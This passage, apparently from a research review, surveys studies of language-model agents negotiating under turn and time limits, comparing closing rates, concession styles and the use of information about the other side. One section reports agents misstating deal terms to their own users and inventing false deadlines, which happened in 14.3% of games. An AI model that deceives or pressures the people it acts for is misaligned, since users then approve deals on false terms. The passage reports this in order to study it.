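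In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two more prompts. One repeated the total time at every turn, and the other told the agents to estimate the time left before each move. They ran each alongside fresh comparison games, because the results for the same model had shifted over the months. These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| What the agents knew about time | GPT-5.1 (chat) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
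|---|---|---|---|
| *First batch* | | | |
| Total, stated once | 2% | 40% | 19% |
| Total, repeated every turn | 7% | 47% | 16% |
| Seconds left, every turn | 23% | 68% | 28% |
| *Second batch* | | | |
| Total, stated once | 2% | 43% | 16% |
| Total, with an instruction to estimate the time left | 36% | 56% | 14% |
| Seconds left, every turn | 24% | 70% | 35% |

Repeating the total helped two of the models a little, so forgetting the deadline was at most a small part of the problem. Self-timing worked better than a countdown for GPT-5.1, worse than a countdown for GPT-4.1, and not at all for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.1 could evidently act on the passage of time when told to keep track of it, but didn't do so unprompted.

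In a version without the speech delay, the instruction cut GPT-5 mini's closing rate at 240 seconds from 98% to 21%. The extra calculation may have used up time, or the model may have misjudged how much time was left and walked away, but the closing rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Speech delay also matters for comparing models, because some of them write very long messages. The table gives the average number and length of messages when agents learned only the total time, with closing rates for both that condition and the countdown:

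| Model | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Deals, total stated once | Deals, seconds left every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.7 | 48 | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 (chat) | 6.7 | 93 | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 106 | 45% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | 99 | 12% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 208 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 216 | 0.3% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 141 | 1% | 3% |
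| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 1.9 | 49 | 0% | 3% |

Models that exchanged fewer than about three messages almost never reached a deal. Each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's messages took about 80 seconds to "speak", so a pair had time for only three or four. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that the model may have been a weak negotiator, but its failure seems to owe at least as much to its long messages. A person with four minutes to agree on seven issues would talk less, but none of these models cut back much. Even with a countdown, GPT-5.1's chat version shortened its messages by only 6%.

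All of these models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. Sehgal and colleagues also did not test people under the same conditions. Still, the results show that interface design can matter more than the length of the limit. An item game with a turn limit and a visible turn counter removes most of the difficulty these agents had.

### Closing when failure pays zero

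Studies in which both sides score zero if they fail to agree also find that most models close nearly all their deals. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such test, TERMS-Bench, in which a language model haggles over a price with a programmed opponent for up to ten rounds. Where a deal could benefit both sides, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did so only 52% of the time.

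The 12 models differed much more in the prices they got. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took 69% of the available gain on average, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro took 52% but closed slightly more deals.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer and a seller who had to agree on an order quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The two had ten rounds, each with one offer and a reply, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations.

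The models took 2.98 rounds on average, while Liang and Xu calculate that fully rational players would take 1.25. When the buyer opens in equilibrium, the seller can infer the level of demand from the offer and accepts it at once. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. The models achieved 95% of the best possible combined profit before this reduction, but only 66% after it.

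The three flagship models negotiated for longer than the three weakest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75, and achieved 98.9% of the best combined profit before discounting, compared with 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, and that side would have been better off letting the rounds run out. The flagships never did this, so their high agreement rate is a better sign of skill than the same rate from a weaker model.

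Three rounds is more than the equilibrium predicts but far fewer than a limit of ten. Agents also finished well before the limit in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, where delay doesn't reduce the payoffs. When no user was involved, they made an average of 2.9 offers each, while the published transcripts show a limit of 40 turns. People, by contrast, tend to hold out until just before the deadline, even when they don't need the time.

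The models may settle early because they treat agreement as a goal in itself, or because the prompts encourage it. Either way, the turn limit rarely affects these games. A 99% agreement rate in a game that usually ends on turn 6 of 40 is almost no evidence of how the agents would behave on turn 39. Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations are better evidence because they were limited to only five turns.

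### Does the last offer bring any advantage?

Sehgal and colleagues' turn limits could also show whether models take advantage of making the last offer that the other agent can still accept. The agent that speaks second makes that offer when there are five turns, and the agent that speaks first makes it when there are six.

Based on the payoff tables, if each agent can see the other's points, one extra turn could change the candidate's score by more than 13,000 points because it changes who makes the last effective offer. If the candidate makes it, the candidate has to leave the manager slightly more than the 4,500-point outside option. The best way is to agree to the largest training budget, which both sides want, and an August 15 start. The manager then scores 4,800 and the candidate 18,300. If the manager makes the last offer, the candidate scores about 4,600 and the manager 15,875.

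A model that reasoned back from the turn limit should do clearly better when it has the last offer, although hidden values would reduce this advantage. Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations at each limit and varied which role began. They report how many ended in a deal but not how the points were split at odd and even limits, which would test this directly.

Liang and Xu's results offer an indirect test. In one of their settings, both players have a discount factor of 0.9. If there are ten offers and both players know the demand, Ståhl's formula gives the opening player 34% of the pie and the player who makes the tenth offer 66%. Changing who opens should therefore move the buyer's share by 32 percentage points.

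Across all four settings, the players' stated patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the profit. Who opened, the level of demand and the model's capability accounted for the other 10%. This suggests the last offer had little effect. The comparison is rough, though, because players in three of the settings had unequal patience, which strongly affects the split and makes a distant last round less important.

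The provider also affected the profit split more than one would expect if the models were reasoning from the structure of the game. When two copies of the same model bargained, buyers took an average of 70% of the profit with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI's models, even though the rules, ten-round limit and patience settings were the same for all of them.

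The transcripts in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* include some of the agents' private reasoning. In one, two agents called Red and Blue divide $100 over up to 40 turns, and Red has the last effective offer, on turn 39. By turn 12, Red has raised its offer from nothing to $15, while Blue has lowered its demand from $95 to $55. Blue's notes mention that the deadline is far away, but neither agent's published notes mention who will make the last offer. In another transcript, Blue has the last effective offer but settles for $43 on turn 20.

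Two games are too few to establish a pattern, and the agents were following advice from simulated users. Still, the results fit Srivastava and Aqlan's experience in the GLEE competition, where opponents usually accepted late offers but few seemed ready to exploit their position when the last offer was theirs to make. Models seem to handle the final reply better than they account for its implications in earlier turns.

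### An opponent that will not move

A rigid opponent makes the final reply harder to choose. Suppose B demands the book and all three balls on every turn and never accepts anything else. A can take the two hats, worth six points, or get nothing. In a single game, A should take the hats. But an agent that always gives in gives other agents a reason to play rigidly.

Smithline and colleagues included an opponent of this kind, called Tough, when they compared nine versions of language models with a trained agent and simple hand-written strategies. Tough exposed consistent weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini were the hardest to exploit and best balanced fairness with the players' combined success.

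Those two models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the ranking of providers has changed since. By late 2026, a Gemini model led Game Arena's bargaining ratings and an OpenAI model came last, though the arena's scoring appears to reward beating the opponent. Smithline and colleagues' method is still useful. If they had tested the models only against one another, they could have missed a weakness against stubborn play, since few of the models play that way.

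They also varied how much strategic advice the prompt contained, and found that adding it in steps reduced obvious mistakes. A model that makes a senseless offer with a bare prompt may therefore be able to avoid it. A test of a turn limit can explain the last effective offer in the prompt, to see whether a model can follow the reasoning, or give only the rules, to see whether the model can work it out unaided.

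### How models spread their concessions

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examined when negotiators concede, which closing rates and final scores don't show. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the offers made by people and four language models. Its measures include whether concessions come in a burst and how rigid the offers are. People adjusted smoothly to their situation and to the other side. The models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, then aimed for much the same outcome whether their position was strong or weak.

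GPT-4.1 mini rarely adapted to a new scenario, but it sometimes made large, badly placed concessions when it had both conversation and background information. GPT-4o mini favoured the buyer throughout. Some models, especially o4-mini, invented outside options. According to *LLM Rationalis?*, listening and asking about the other side's needs made up 30% of people's strategic moves but less than 5% of any model's.

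Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better. The models they name are all small ones from 2024 and 2025, so their finding is weak evidence about the strongest models. The flagship models Liang and Xu tested clearly outperformed weaker models from the same providers, at least at finding a profitable contract.

Zhang and colleagues tracked prices round by round in games with a ten-round limit and a payoff of zero for failing to agree. They found five styles. Some models open with an extreme price and hold it, some open with an extreme price and then concede, some stay near the middle, some mostly accept offers, and some mostly refuse them. Each model kept its style against all six kinds of programmed opponent.

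A fixed bargaining style works poorly in a game where the value of waiting changes each turn. In TERMS-Bench, the programmed opponent becomes more likely to accept a given offer as the limit approaches, which rewards agents that hold firm for a while. But every game had ten rounds, so if a model drops its price in round 6, we can't tell whether it is responding to the four rounds that remain or always drops its price after five.

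In some experiments, researchers tell the models how to negotiate as turns run out. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate the sale of a car. They prompted the models to push for better terms from turn 6 and to converge on a deal from turn 16. From turn 31, they announced a final round and told the models to accept any offer above their minimum. Larger concessions after turn 16 would therefore show only that the models follow instructions.

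None of these studies measures how much language models concede on each turn of an item game with a forced-zero ending. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* comes closest by measuring the average concession per offer, but an average can't distinguish steady concessions from a single large one near the end. A researcher could fill this gap by having the same models play the same deals with limits of 10 and 30 turns and recording what each offer is worth to the agent making it.

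### What changes when an agent has a user

Agents may settle early partly because nobody has told them to hold out. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* tests something close to this by comparing two conditions. In one, each agent's prompt contains its private values. In the other, one agent has to learn its values from a simulated user, whom it can consult during the negotiation and who has to approve the deal. The comparison covers seven games and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with the same model playing both sides.

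In six of the games, players get zero if the turns run out. Two of these matter most here because the players divide a fixed pool or sum. In one, they divide books, hats and balls. In the other, called Ultimatum, they negotiate over $100, alternating offers over many turns, so only the end resembles a true ultimatum game.

In Ultimatum, the agent with a user earned 25.9% more than an agent without one. In the item game, it earned 0.7% less on average, a difference that chance could explain. The effect varied by model, with GPT-5.6 Luna gaining 4.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash losing 5.2%.

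Across the seven games, agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and they conceded in smaller steps in both Ultimatum and the item game. When the total is fixed, holding out like this takes money from the other side. In the item game, an agent also has to find out which items the other side wants, and holding out doesn't help with that. Agents with a user opened with less demanding offers in the item game, which may be another reason they gained nothing there.

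The gain came from the user's advice rather than the user's presence. When the user answered every question by leaving the decision to the agent, the average gain across all games disappeared. When the user gave advice only at the start, the gain was 7.0%, about half of the 13.7% with full participation. A few instructions can therefore change the models' usual willingness to settle. A low score in a forced-zero game may reflect how a model bargains without advice more than how well it can bargain.

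These averages include failed games, so they don't show whether the gains came from better deals or from fewer failures.

Having a user also made agents less accurate, including about time. In the $100 game described above, Blue warned on turn 10 that both sides would get nothing unless they moved faster, but wrote in its private notes that there was no urgency because 30 turns remained. In another game, an agent told its own user that it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no clock. False urgency towards the other side was rare, but rose from 0.2% of games to 0.9% when the agent had a user.

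Other errors were more common. In one item game, the agent told the user that the current offer gave them both hats and the ball, but the offer did not include the ball. The user approved the deal on that basis, then rejected it after seeing the real terms. Agents misled or wrongly pressured their users in 14.3% of games overall, with rates of 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. This behaviour had no measurable link with the payout.

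### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows the other side's values should be able to find better trades. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether models do so when negotiating a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some games, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The prompt also explained how to use the list, for example by conceding what the other side values only in return for something.

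Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. With Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model from 2025, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 1 is an agent's ideal contract and 0 is its walk-away point. DeepSeek-R1 buyers also gained 0.07 when only the seller had the information.

In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. Cosentino and colleagues checked whether each new offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the agent's own most valuable terms. Concessions usually came with no such improvement. Sellers gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a higher price. The first price anyone mentioned predicted the final price much better than either side's actual priorities did.

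They then required agents to write a trade plan before every offer, naming something to give and something to demand, but this also failed. In one game, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by adding accessories and asking for the allowance to go back to $5,000. Each offer made sense on its own, but the agents were trying to make two different trades.

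Cosentino and colleagues average the scores over completed deals. If we count failed games as zero, as in a forced-zero ending, the results for Qwen3-235B look worse:

| | Buyer's score in completed deals | Seller's score in completed deals | Games without a deal | Combined score, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither informed | 0.65 | 0.45 | 5% | 1.05 |
| Neither informed, trade plans | 0.67 | 0.41 | 5% | 1.03 |
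| Both informed | 0.73 | 0.44 | 13% | 1.01 |
| Both informed, trade plans | 0.70 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.93 |

Informed agents made fewer but more efficient deals, and the extra failures to agree cancelled out the gain in efficiency. With DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation gives about 0.98 to 1.00 in every condition, so information and plans made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues' results are more favourable to the strongest models. They gave some agents the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden price limit, urgency and attitude. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its usual score and that of a calculated best strategy, but revealing the true values closed the whole gap. GPT-4o mini gained little from either kind of help.

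The result probably differs from the car sale because the agents had to use the information differently. In a price negotiation, an agent that knows the other side's limit can hold out for a price close to it, whereas in the car sale it has to combine ten terms into a trade, and a ranked list doesn't show how much each term is worth. The models were also from different generations. A useful test would be to have Claude Opus 4.7 play the item game knowing the other side's values, because the best trade there is easy to calculate and a missed one is easy to detect.

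Zhang and colleagues asked models to state their beliefs about the opponent after every round. Even without hidden information, none of the leading models had more accurate beliefs after ten rounds than at the start, and some had less accurate ones. The models also earned less when the opponent's messages gave honest clues about its attitude. Friendly messages led them to concede too much. In an item game, a model that failed to learn about its opponent would lose one of the main benefits of a longer turn limit, since early offers are useful mainly for what they reveal.

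Agents that are good at finding trades aren't necessarily good at closing deals. In Sehgal and colleagues' hiring negotiation, the best contract is worth 23,800 points to the pair, and a random one is worth roughly 18,000. When agents knew only the total time, GPT-4.1 closed the most deals, but its last offers averaged about 18,800 points. GPT-5's last offers averaged 21,500, but it closed only 1% of its deals. Agents could leave some issues blank, which may have lowered these averages, but GPT-5 still proposed better contracts than GPT-4.1 and usually ran out of time before they were accepted.
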